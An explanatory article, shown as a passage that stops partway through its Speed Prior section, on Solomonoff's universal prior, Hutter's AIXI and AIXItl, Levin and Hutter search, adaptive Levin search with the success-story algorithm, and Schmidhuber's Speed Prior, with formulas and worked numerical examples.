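# The Speed Prior, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver and the Gödel Machine: computable alternatives to universal induction and AIXI

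## Universal induction and AIXI, and why neither can be computed

Ray Solomonoff published universal induction in 1964 as a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would predict the next item in a sequence of data. Marcus Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action in 2000 with AIXI. His paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, proposed AIXI as a definition of an ideal agent, one that maximizes its expected reward in an environment it does not know beforehand. Both are still reference points. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places "Universal AI" at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence.

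No computer can carry out universal induction or AIXI. Between 2000 and 2006 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, where Hutter also worked, proposed three alternatives that a computer can run, at least in principle. The Speed Prior assigns higher probability to data that some program can produce quickly. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) searches for solutions to a series of problems, reusing its earlier solutions. The Gödel machine is a program that rewrites its own code once it has found a proof that the change is beneficial. All three lack some of the theoretical strengths of universal induction and AIXI.

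### Programs as hypotheses

Suppose someone has watched a sequence of bits and wants to predict the next one. A statistician would normally pick a family of models and give each a prior probability, a degree of belief before any data arrive. Solomonoff used all computer programs as the family. Any program whose output begins with the observed bits is a possible explanation, and the next bit it prints is its prediction.

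The theory needs a universal machine, a fixed computer that can run any program. Program lengths in bits and run times in steps always refer to this machine. It is usually a monotone machine, which reads its program one bit at a time without going back, writes its output one bit at a time without erasing, and need never stop. Its programs are self-delimiting, which means they carry no end marker because the machine's own operation determines when it reads another bit. A program for a string x is the sequence of bits the machine has read when it finishes writing x. No program for x can be the beginning of a longer program for x, since the machine would have written x before it reached the extra bits.

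Now let coin flips supply the input. The chance that the first ℓ flips spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, so every additional bit halves a program's probability. Solomonoff's universal prior M gives each string x the total probability of all the programs that print it:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the universal machine, ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and x* stands for any output that starts with x. The sum covers only minimal programs. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that a program is minimal if no shorter beginning of it already produces an output starting with x, so a minimal program need not be the shortest description of x.

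In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) interprets the formula as a compromise between two old maxims. The sum keeps every explanation that fits the data, as Epicurus advised. The weights follow Occam's razor by favouring the simplest explanation, with simplicity measured by length in bits.

To predict, one divides. The probability that bit b follows the string x is

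$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

Some programs print x and then nothing more, either because they halt or because they run forever without further output. They contribute to M(x) but to neither M(x0) nor M(x1), so the probabilities of the two continuations given x can add up to less than 1. M is therefore called a semimeasure rather than a probability measure, for which the sum would always be 1.

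### A worked example

One program for the 100-bit string 0101…01 prints 01 repeatedly. Another contains all 100 bits and copies them to the output. The exact lengths depend on the machine, but if the repeating program is 20 bits long and the copy instruction is 10, the copying program is 110 bits long. The repeating program then has weight $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and the copying program has weight $2^{-110}$. The first weight is $2^{90}$, or roughly $10^{27}$, times the second.

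After only ten bits, 0101010101, both programs are 20 bits long and have the same weight. The repeating program puts all its weight on 0 as the next bit. The copying program must read another input bit to print the next one, and that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it splits its weight evenly. If these were the only two programs, the probability of 0 would be 75 percent. After 100 bits, the same calculation gives a probability of only $2^{-91}$ that the next bit breaks the pattern.

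The true M predicts with less certainty than this, because it also includes programs such as "print 01 fifty times, then print only 1s". Such a program only has to specify the number fifty, which takes far less code than listing 100 bits. Hutter calculated that after a string of n ones, the probability that a 0 comes next is $2^{-K(n)}$ up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. M therefore gives a 0 a higher probability after $2^{20}$ ones than after some similar number of ones that has no short description. Hutter concedes that this looks odd, but shows that such spikes in probability cannot be too large too often.

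### Dominance and the bound on errors

The case for M as an ideal predictor rests on a property called dominance. Let μ be any probability distribution over sequences that a program can compute, for instance the distribution of a coin that lands heads two times in three. Then there is a positive constant c, which depends on μ but not on x, such that for every string x

$$M(x) \ge c\,\mu(x)$$

This holds because the universal machine can imitate any such source. Some finite program makes it use all further coin flips as random input to generate a sequence with distribution μ. If K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program, the coin flips produce that program with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and the output then follows μ, so c can be $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

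A bound on the total error follows in a few lines. Let the data be a fixed infinite sequence $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ that some program of K bits prints. That program alone ensures that M gives every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-K}$. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of the first n bits is the product of the n separate predictions:

$$M(x_1\mid\epsilon)\,M(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots M(x_n\mid x_1\ldots x_{n-1}) \ge 2^{-K}$$

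where ε is the empty string and M(ε) equals 1. Suppose that the predictor always bets on the likelier bit. Whenever it loses the bet, the bit that did occur had a probability of at most one half, so the product shrinks by at least half. A product that stays above $2^{-K}$ can halve no more than K times. The predictor therefore makes at most K mistakes over the whole infinite sequence, a limit that *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) also gives. For 0101… with the 20-bit program, that means at most 20 mistakes, ever.

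The logarithm of the same product limits the probability that M withholds from the correct bits. Since $1-a \le -\ln a$ for every a between 0 and 1,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1-M(x_t\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})\bigr) \le -\ln M(x_1\ldots x_n) \le K\ln 2$$

The right-hand side does not grow with n. The withheld probability must therefore shrink towards zero as the sequence goes on.

When chance plays a part in the data, even a predictor that knows μ will make mistakes, and the fair question is how many more M makes. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected squared differences between the predictions of M and those of μ have a finite sum. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, that theorem still gave no satisfactory bound on the number of errors. Hutter supplied one. Let each prediction incur a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong bit and 0 for a right one. Write $L_n^{\mu}$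 for the expected total loss over n steps of the best predictor that knows μ, and $L_n^{M}$ for that of the predictor that uses M. The bound, in the form that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives it, is

$$0 \le L_n^{M}-L_n^{\mu} \le 2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu}\,\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}$$

Not knowing μ adds at most a fixed amount of loss proportional to the complexity of μ, plus a term that grows only with the square root of the unavoidable loss. Suppose the source has a 100-bit description. If a predictor that knows μ makes 10,000 errors, M makes at most about 1,800 more, or 18 percent. If that predictor makes a million errors, M makes at most about 16,800 more, or less than 2 percent. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) note in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that bounds of this form are tight, so they cannot be improved in general.

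The weakness of the error bounds is that the constant K(μ) depends on the universal machine, and the theory does not specify which machine to use. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so their versions of M differ by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. Hutter accepts that predictions for short strings can be arbitrary. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes tying the choice to the information the predictor already has, which makes the dependence explicit but does not remove it.

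Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, raises a deeper doubt about Occam's razor itself. Many input distributions other than fair coin flips generate the same class of universal priors, but with them the simple link between probability and program length disappears. M predicts well because of its dominance, and on Sterkenburg's reading it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. The argument is persuasive as far as the convergence theorems go. It also suggests judging any substitute for M by which distributions it still dominates and with how large a constant.

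### Why M cannot be computed

M(x) can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each in turn, and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x), but at any moment some programs are still running and might yet print x. For example, one program might search for an odd perfect number and print x if it finds one. Its weight belongs in the sum only if such a number exists, and running the program can never show that none does.

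Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. The same is true of whether a program will ever print x. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that answers all such questions, would be enough to compute M(x) to any accuracy. Without one, there is no way to estimate how far the running total falls short of M(x).

This explains the difficulty but does not prove that every other method must fail. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof. Suppose that a program could compute M. A second program could then use it to build a sequence bit by bit. At each step, the second program computes the probability that the next bit is 1, then writes 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. Every bit therefore has a conditional probability of at most one half,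 so the first t bits have probability at most $2^{-t}$ under M, which tends to zero as t grows. But because a program produced the sequence, dominance implies that the probability of the first t bits under M stays above some fixed positive number for every t. This contradiction shows that no program computes M.

The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used a version of it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's system of inductive logic. It shows that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which the predictor never settles down to correct predictions. Any computable replacement for M, including the Speed Prior, must therefore fail on some sequences that M learns, and the best one can hope for is that those sequences matter little.

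Prediction is harder than approximating M from below, because it requires the ratio M(xb)/M(x). The estimates of the numerator and denominator both increase over time, so the estimate of the ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter prove that the conditional probabilities of M are only limit-computable. This means a program can print a series of guesses that converges to the right value, but there is no computable way to tell when the guesses are close. Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline must therefore stop the series at some point. Sterkenburg observes that if the stopping rule is computable, so is the resulting predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it again.

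### From prediction to action

A predictor's bets leave the data unchanged. An agent's actions change what it will see next, and some of them cannot be undone. AIXI lives in cycles numbered 1 to m, where m is the length of its life. In cycle k it takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

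$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl(r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum is M with actions added. Each program q is a possible environment: it takes the actions as input and prints observations and rewards. The sum covers the programs that would answer the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly the observations and rewards in question, and it weights each of them by $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out, and this is how AIXI learns.
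- The parenthesis holds the reward from the present cycle to the end of life.
- The alternating sums and maxima stand for planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action given everything seen up to that point. They alternate because actions and responses do.
- The outermost "arg max" selects the action with which the best plan begins.

For example, suppose one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Under the shorter program, action A earns a reward of 1 and action B earns nothing. Under the longer one, A earns nothing and B earns 3. The shorter program has four times the weight, so A scores 4 against 3 for B, and AIXI chooses A. If B earned 5 under the longer program, AIXI would choose B, even though that program is less likely.

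AIXI's predictions converge as M's do, but the bound on M's prediction loss does not extend to AIXI's rewards. Hutter states in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no active agent can have a comparable guarantee. A wrong prediction adds one unit of loss and does not change the next bit, whereas a single bad move can lose a game. Hutter's claim that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible therefore rests on weaker notions of optimality, which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* calls into question.

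AIXI is at least as hard to compute as M. In 2009, Hutter described its actions as limit-computable for a fixed finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that the standard version, which has an infinite horizon, is not limit-computable. One obstacle is that when two actions have exactly the same value, the agent could take either, but it may be unable to establish the tie with any finite amount of calculation. Another is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future is conditional on the agent surviving forever. An agent that accepts actions within a small margin ε of the best, and uses a different definition of value, is limit-computable. This is a theoretical advance, but such an agent still could not tell when to stop calculating and act. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, limits the length and run time of the programs it considers.

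### Three different tasks

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) asks how best to predict the future, search for the solution to a new problem, and act to maximize future reward. A method that is optimal for one of these tasks may be of little use for another.

M is used for prediction, and the Speed Prior is a replacement for it. A predictor is judged by its loss on unseen data.

In search problems, solutions are easy to check, as with finding a way out of a maze or the factors of a number. A searcher can propose candidates and test them until one passes, without predicting anything, so it only has to minimize the time this takes. OOPS is a method for problems of this kind.

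The third task is to earn reward over a single lifetime, which Schmidhuber distinguishes from search with an example. In each trial, an agent may open one of two boxes. In trial n the left box holds 100n Swiss francs and the right box holds $2^n$, but the agent doesn't know this rule. The left box pays more for the first nine trials, so a good searcher that looks for the policy with the best record will settle on "open the left box". In trial 10 the right box holds 1,024 francs and the left 1,000, and the gap widens quickly after that. An agent that maximizes lifetime reward should work out the rule and switch before it has seen the right box pay more.

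AIXI and the Gödel machine both address this third task, but they treat computation time differently. Hutter says the theory of AIXI mostly neglects it, because the next cycle begins only when the agent has finished its calculation, however long that takes. The Gödel machine's computation uses up part of the lifetime in which it must earn its reward.

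## Levin search, Hutter search and AIXItl, 1973 to 2002

Solomonoff's prior gives every program a weight but sets no limit on how long to run it, so the calculation never ends. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a two-page paper on search problems, which stated that an optimal general search method exists. The algorithm now called Levin search gives each program a time limit based on its weight. Marcus Hutter built on it in a computable version of AIXI in 2000 and a faster general problem solver in 2002.

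### Levin search

Levin search is for problems whose solutions are quick to check. A typical problem is to find a y for which g(y) = x, given a number x and an easily computed function g. In factoring, for example, g multiplies two numbers together.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with just two algorithms. Suppose both might solve a problem, and nobody knows which is faster. Running them side by side until one finishes takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does the same with all programs. There are infinitely many of them, so they cannot have equal shares of the time. Each program q instead gets a share equal to its prior probability P(q), which is usually $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Schmidhuber gives the procedure in this form:

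1. Set a time limit T = 1.
2. Run every program q for up to P(q)·T steps, including the time it takes to check q's output. Stop if an output passes the check.
3. Double T and go back to step 2.

A program whose allowance is less than one step does not start until a later round, so each round runs only finitely many programs. Programs that would run forever cannot stall the search, because the limit cuts them off.

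Suppose a 3-bit program solves the problem in 10 steps. Its share of each round is 1/8, so it gets 8 steps in the round with T = 64, which is too few. In the next round, with T = 128, it gets 16 and succeeds. All the rounds up to and including that one take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255 steps.

The general bound follows in the same way. Let p be a program that needs f(k) steps, including the check, for a problem of size k. It succeeds in the first round in which P(p)·T is at least f(k). Since T doubles each time, T is then less than 2f(k)/P(p). The round takes at most T steps, because the shares add up to no more than 1, and all earlier rounds together take less than T. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

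$$2T < \frac{4f(k)}{P(p)}$$

steps. Computer scientists write this as O(f(k)/P(p)), where the O() notation leaves out fixed factors such as the 4. The probability P(p) doesn't depend on k either, so they can go further and write O(f(k)). This is asymptotic optimality: the search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor, however large the constant.

Optimality up to a constant factor is a weaker property than it sounds. The textbook writers Ming Li and Paul Vitányi describe a cruder search that runs the first program on a list every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on. The millionth program gets $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ of the steps, whereas Levin search would give it about $2^{-40}$. Yet Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, points out that the crude search is asymptotically as good. Levin search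 is itself a program on the list, so the crude search runs it too and is slower by only a constant factor.

The constant factor in Levin search is 1/P(p), which is $2^\ell$ for a program p of ℓ bits. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, doubt that a general-purpose language can express the fastest solution to many concrete problems in fewer than 50 bits, which is about six characters of text. For a 50-bit program, the constant is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. If that program runs in a millionth of a second, the search could take 36 years, even without the extra factor of 4.

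A language designed for the problem can make Levin search's constant factor manageable. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering applied the search to a maze with 952 free squares in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997). The agent could sense only whether the way was free ahead, to its left and to its right. Its language had nine instructions. Eight were of the type "walk forward until the left side is free, then turn left", and the ninth was a jump that could repeat earlier instructions. After about 97 million steps, the search found a four-instruction program that reached the goal by a shortest path of 127 steps. The program made the agent walk to the fifth opening on the left and turn left, six times in a row.

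Random search and two versions of Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, did not solve this maze within a billion steps. A third version of Q-learning, which was given its exact position, solved it in about 695,000 steps on average. Levin search did well because the maze looked complicated but a short program could solve it. The winning program's prior probability was about one in 3.8 million, far higher than it would have been in a general-purpose language. The nine instructions could not express every program, so the search was no longer universal.

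According to Schaul and Schmidhuber, a more general language unavoidably means a larger slowdown. In their test, they combined two existing solvers for logic puzzles, giving one a third of the time and dividing the rest among differently randomized runs of the other. This split guarantees that the combination is never more than three times slower than the better solver, but the combination can only be as good as the solvers it contains.

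### Kt complexity

Levin also defined a measure of complexity that fits this search. The ordinary complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, regardless of how long the program takes. Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of the run time:

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}\bigl\{\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p)\bigr\}$$

Here t(p) is the number of steps p takes to print x. An extra bit of length adds 1 to the sum, as does doubling the run time. Suppose only two programs print x, one of 20 bits that takes $2^{40}$ steps and one of 45 bits that takes $2^{10}$. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its run time gives 60 for the first and 55 for the second. K(x) is therefore 20, the length of the shorter program, while Kt(x) is 55, the sum for the faster one.

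Levin search would also find the 45-bit program first. The program gets a $2^{-45}$ share of the total time, so it completes its $2^{10}$ steps once the total reaches about $2^{55}$. In general, Kt(x) is roughly the logarithm of the time Levin search takes to produce x, excluding checking time.

Kt is computable, unlike K, because a program that has run too long can be ruled out. K is uncomputable for the same reason as M, which is that a program still running might yet print x. Once some program has printed x with a length plus log runtime of 55, the only other programs that matter for Kt are those that could achieve a lower sum. There are finitely many of these, and each needs to run for only a limited time.

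### Hutter search

Levin search must check every candidate answer, which is a problem when checking is slow. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The textbook method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and a faster known method takes a constant multiple of $n^{2.81}$. Hutter reckons that checking a product takes about as long as computing it, and Levin search would have to repeat the check an enormous number of times.

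Hutter search avoids checking answers by using only programs that come with a proof of correctness. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as a search through all proofs in a formal system instead of all programs. The user supplies a precise specification of the problem, which can be a slow program p* that solves it. Three processes then run in parallel on an input x:

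- Process A gets 10 percent of the time and goes through all possible proofs. Whenever it finds a proof that some program p always gives the same output as p*, and that p's run time never exceeds a bound t, it adds p and t to a list.
- Process B gets another 10 percent. It calculates the bounds on the list for the input x, giving each pair a share of $2^{-\ell(p)-\ell(t)}$, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far.
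- Process C gets the remaining 80 percent. It runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then starts afresh for 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on, always using the best program known at that moment. When a run finishes, C prints the result and everything stops.

Hutter proved that for every program p that has such a proof, with time bound $t_p$, the total time on input x is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

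where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on x. The factor of 5 comes from the restarts. Once C has a program that needs at most $t_p(x)$ steps, its successful run has a limit of no more than twice that number. All of C's runs together take at most twice as long again, or $4t_p(x)$ steps. Since C has only 80 percent of the time, the total is $4t_p(x)/0.8 = 5t_p(x)$.

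Giving C a larger share lowers the factor to just above 4, and Hutter could not reduce it further in the 2002 paper. Schmidhuber, citing a personal communication, reports in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that Hutter later reduced it to 1 + ε for any positive ε.

If some undiscovered algorithm could be proved to multiply matrices in about $n^2\log n$ steps, Hutter search would already match it to within a factor of 5 on large enough inputs. The drawback is the additive constant $c_p$. Process A has to work through all shorter proofs before it reaches the one it needs, so $c_p$ is about $40\cdot 2^{L+1}\cdot L^2$ for a proof of L bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which would fit in two lines of text, $c_p$ exceeds $10^{300}$ steps. Process A can save its progress for later inputs, but this doesn't shorten the wait for the first answer.

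The theorem also depends on a time bound that is quick to calculate. Where none exists, B can count the program's steps as it runs, but then the large constant $d_p$ multiplies the run time again. The restriction to provable programs is also essential, because Manuel Blum had shown in the 1960s that some problems have no fastest program: for every program that solves them, there is a much faster one. Hutter search avoids this result by ignoring any program without a proof.

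The computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that Hutter search is correct but its own proof system cannot prove that it is. Its answers are reliable only if the system never proves a falsehood, so a proof of correctness within the system would also prove the system consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof for any consistent system of this strength.

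### AIXItl

Hutter search grew out of AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI that Hutter had presented in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Hutter had considered making AIXI computable by leaving out environments whose programs are too long or too slow and then planning as before, but he found this disappointing. In chess, the resulting agent would be guaranteed to beat only players that examine every line of play, and such players play poorly when they have to move in a reasonable time.

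AIXItl searches over complete agents. It considers every program of at most l bits that chooses an action within t steps per cycle. Each program also outputs a rating, an estimate of the total reward the agent would receive if that program took control. AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating.

Without a further rule, a useless program that always output an enormous rating would win every vote. Hutter therefore admits a program only if there is a proof, at most L bits long, that its rating never exceeds its true expected reward, whatever has happened so far. Nobody can compute the true expected reward, because it is an expectation over all of AIXI's possible environments. But like M, it can be approximated from below, so a program with enough time can output a provable rating as close to it as one likes.

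The agent works in two stages:

1. Before its life begins, it generates every string of L bits and checks whether the string is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. It keeps the programs that pass and are no longer than l bits.
2. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs on the history so far. A program that takes more than t steps gets a rating of zero. The agent then carries out the action with the highest rating.

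According to the 2000 paper, the first stage takes about $L\cdot 2^L$ steps. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter raises this estimate to $L^2\cdot 2^L$, because checking a proof of L bits takes about $L^2$ steps. Each cycle after that takes about $t\cdot 2^l$ steps.

For l = 100, which is about a dozen characters of code, $2^l$ is roughly $1.3\times10^{30}$. If each program gets a million steps, one cycle takes $1.3\times10^{36}$ steps. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need 40 billion years to choose a single action, nearly three times the age of the universe. The preparation takes far longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. With L = 1,000, it would take at least $10^{304}$ steps.

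Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as "effectively intelligent" as any agent within the limits l, t and L. This comparison uses the ratings, not the rewards that the agents go on to earn. Suppose one program can prove that it will earn at least 5 and would earn 50, while another can prove that it will earn at least 6 and would earn 7. AIXItl follows the second program. Hutter acknowledges that a program might act well but be unable to justify its actions in reasonable time, though he doubts that good decisions and their justification can be completely separate in complex agents.

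Another difficulty is that AIXItl can follow a different program in every cycle. Hutter compares this to taking over a half-finished chess game from another player, whose strategy may be hard to continue.

### Learning from earlier searches

Neither Levin search nor Hutter search uses the solution to one problem to speed up the next. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA tried to shorten Levin search by adjusting P based on experience. Marco Wiering and Schmidhuber introduced adaptive Levin search in 1996. After each successful search, the method raises the probability of each instruction in the successful program from $P$ to $P+\gamma(1-P)$, where the learning rate γ lies between 0 and 1. It multiplies the probability of each alternative instruction at the same position by $1-\gamma$.

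With nine equally likely instructions and γ = 0.32, a single success raises an instruction's probability from 11 to 40 percent. A program of four such instructions becomes about 160 times as probable, and the bound on the time to find it again falls by the same factor. This risks overfitting, because if the next problem needs a different program, that program may now be harder to find.

The success-story algorithm, also from Schmidhuber's group, guards against this. Before every change, it saves the old probabilities, the time and the total reward so far. At certain checkpoints, it calculates the average reward per step since each change still in force. If the average since the latest change is no higher than the average since the one before it, the algorithm restores the saved probabilities and tests the preceding change in the same way.

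For example, suppose an agent has earned 100 units of reward in 1,000 steps. It changed its probabilities at step 400, when it had earned 30, and again at step 800, when it had earned 84. Its average reward per step is 0.10 since the start, 0.117 since step 400 and 0.08 since step 800. The algorithm undoes the change at step 800 and keeps the one at step 400.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested both methods in a maze with seven goals, numbered in order of difficulty. The agent first had to find goals 1 to 4 in ten successive rounds, then goals 1 to 5 in another ten, and so on. The table gives the number of steps, in thousands, in the first round with each set of goals. "Reset" means that the researchers restored the original probabilities whenever the set changed.

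| Method | Goals 1–4 | Goals 1–5 | Goals 1–6 | Goals 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Adaptive, reset | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
| Adaptive, no reset | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| Adaptive with success-story algorithm, reset | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 |
| Adaptive with success-story algorithm, no reset | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

Experience greatly reduced the search. The best method took 873,000 steps for all 40 rounds, while a single plain search for the seven goals took 27.8 million. But the overfitting is also visible with goals 1 to 5, where both adaptive methods did worse when they kept what they had learned from the first four goals than when they started again. The success-story algorithm lowered the step counts for these goals, but keeping the earlier learning still added just over 100,000 steps, about as many as without the algorithm.

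These figures are for each method's best learning rate. Without the success-story algorithm, only low learning rates worked when the probabilities carried over from one set to the next. With it, the agent solved every task at every rate the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 0.95.

In another experiment, the group let the learner control how it changed itself. One of its instructions raised the probability of other instructions, including itself, and the success-story algorithm undid changes that did not help. The learner had to compute a series of functions ending with $(x+y-z)^8$. Random search would have needed about $10^{17}$ attempts to find the last one, while the learner needed about $10^8$. It made about 500,000 changes to itself, of which about 200 remained at the end. The difficulty of the series rose gradually, since each of the last three functions is the square of the one before.

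The success-story algorithm evaluates a change only by what has happened since, and it tries each change only once because the agent's life never restarts. Reward may rise for reasons unrelated to the change, and Schmidhuber and colleagues could make no general prediction about how fast an agent would improve. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber identifies this reliance on measurement as the algorithm's main weakness compared with proof.

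### What the constants hide

By 2002 Schmidhuber considered asymptotic optimality the wrong goal. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* calls Levin search and Hutter search academic exercises, arguing that constants above $2^{500}$ make no sense in this universe. Schmidhuber adds that the last-place runner in an Olympic 100-metre final is also only a constant factor slower than the winner. Levin seems to have agreed, since the paper quotes him as saying: "Only math nerds would consider $2^{500}$ finite." That number is about $3\times10^{150}$, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

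The maze experiments show that the complaint about large constants does not apply to every use of Levin search, because a well-chosen language can keep the constant in the millions. The complaint is hard to answer for a general-purpose language, where a 63-character solution is longer than 500 bits, and harder still for Hutter search and AIXItl, whose constants grow exponentially with the length of a formal proof.

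Hutter had given a similar warning about the O() notation, and ended the 2002 paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow at practical sizes. Hutter wrote that the evidence so far seemed to suggest it does. Schmidhuber responded by replacing asymptotic optimality with bias-optimality, a standard that takes the constants into account, and designing OOPS to come close to meeting it.

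## The Speed Prior, 2000 to 2002

Levin search takes run time into account when it looks for solutions, but it makes no predictions. The ideal for prediction was still the universal prior M, which weights each program by its length alone, so it gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. For example, a short program could go through all chess positions in a fixed order and print 1 for each position that White can win with perfect play and 0 for every other. No computer can work out perfect play from most chess positions, but if the program is 10,000 bits long, M gives the first million bits of its output a probability of at least $2^{-10{,}000}$, while a typical million-bit string gets about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

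In *Speed Prior*, a recorded lecture from Serious Science, Schmidhuber objects that data of this kind are not simple in the intuitive sense. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* introduced his alternative in 2000. In it he asked what probability distribution the history of the universe might come from, and offered the Speed Prior as the most plausible answer. His brother Christof, a theoretical physicist, had prompted this part of the paper by complaining that an earlier paper, from 1997, ignored computing time. A separate conference paper on the Speed Prior followed in 2002.

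### The postulate

The Speed Prior rests on the postulate that the total prior probability of all data that take longer than time t to compute should be inversely proportional to t. For example, all data that take more than a million steps to compute should together have a thousandth of the probability of all data that take more than a thousand steps. Schmidhuber later weakened this to "at most inversely proportional".

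The reasoning is that whatever computes the data has limited resources and is more likely to use a small amount of them than a large one. The lecture from Serious Science compares this with the files on a personal computer. Most took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few took hours and very few took days. These examples support a decline in probability but not a particular rate of decline. A prior under which the total falls as $1/t^2$ would fit them just as well.

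### FAST

To apply the postulate, Schmidhuber had to define how long a string takes to compute. He used an algorithm called FAST, which computes every computable string. FAST is Levin search without the check for a solution, so it never stops. It works in phases, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. In phase i, run every program of ℓ bits, for each ℓ up to i, for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps.
2. Write the outputs one after another with blanks between them, and go on to phase i + 1.

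In phase 3, for example, 1-bit programs get four steps, 2-bit programs get two and 3-bit programs get one. In phase 4, these programs all start again with twice as many steps, and 4-bit programs run for the first time, for one step.

FAST is much quicker than the obvious method of listing all strings in order of length. On such a list, a string of 100 ones comes after more than $2^{100}$ others. FAST prints it as soon as a short program that repeats 1 has run for enough steps to print 100 of them. FAST produces any sequence as quickly as the fastest program for it, up to a constant factor.

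Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gave it half the probability. The Speed Prior is

$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}S_i(x),\qquad S_i(x)=\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The second sum covers all programs p whose output starts with x by the time their steps in phase i run out. As i grows, the sum includes slower programs, and $S_i(x)$ rises towards M(x). Using M therefore puts all the probability on infinitely late phases, and Schmidhuber argues that phases requiring unlimited computing time should have no probability. S is instead a weighted average over the finite phases, with the most weight on the early ones.

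This average satisfies the postulate. A string that does not appear in the first $k$ phases can get its probability only from later phases, whose weights add up to $2^{-k}$. By Schmidhuber's count, the first $k$ phases take about $2^{k+1}$ steps. Each additional phase therefore doubles the total time and halves the remaining probability.

### Trading length against time

Suppose that two programs print x. One is 10 bits long and needs $2^{10}$ steps. In phase i it gets $2^{i-10}$ steps, so it first prints x in phase 20. The other is only 5 bits long but needs $2^{20}$ steps, about a million, and first gets that many in phase 25. A program that prints x in one phase also prints it in every later phase. The two contributions to S(x) are therefore

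$$2^{-10}\,(2^{-20}+2^{-21}+\cdots)=2^{-10}\cdot2^{-19}=2^{-29}$$

$$2^{-5}\,(2^{-25}+2^{-26}+\cdots)=2^{-5}\cdot2^{-24}=2^{-29}$$

The second program is 5 bits shorter but $2^{10}$ times slower, and the two effects cancel exactly. Since $2^{10}=4^5$, each bit saved offsets a factor of four in running time.

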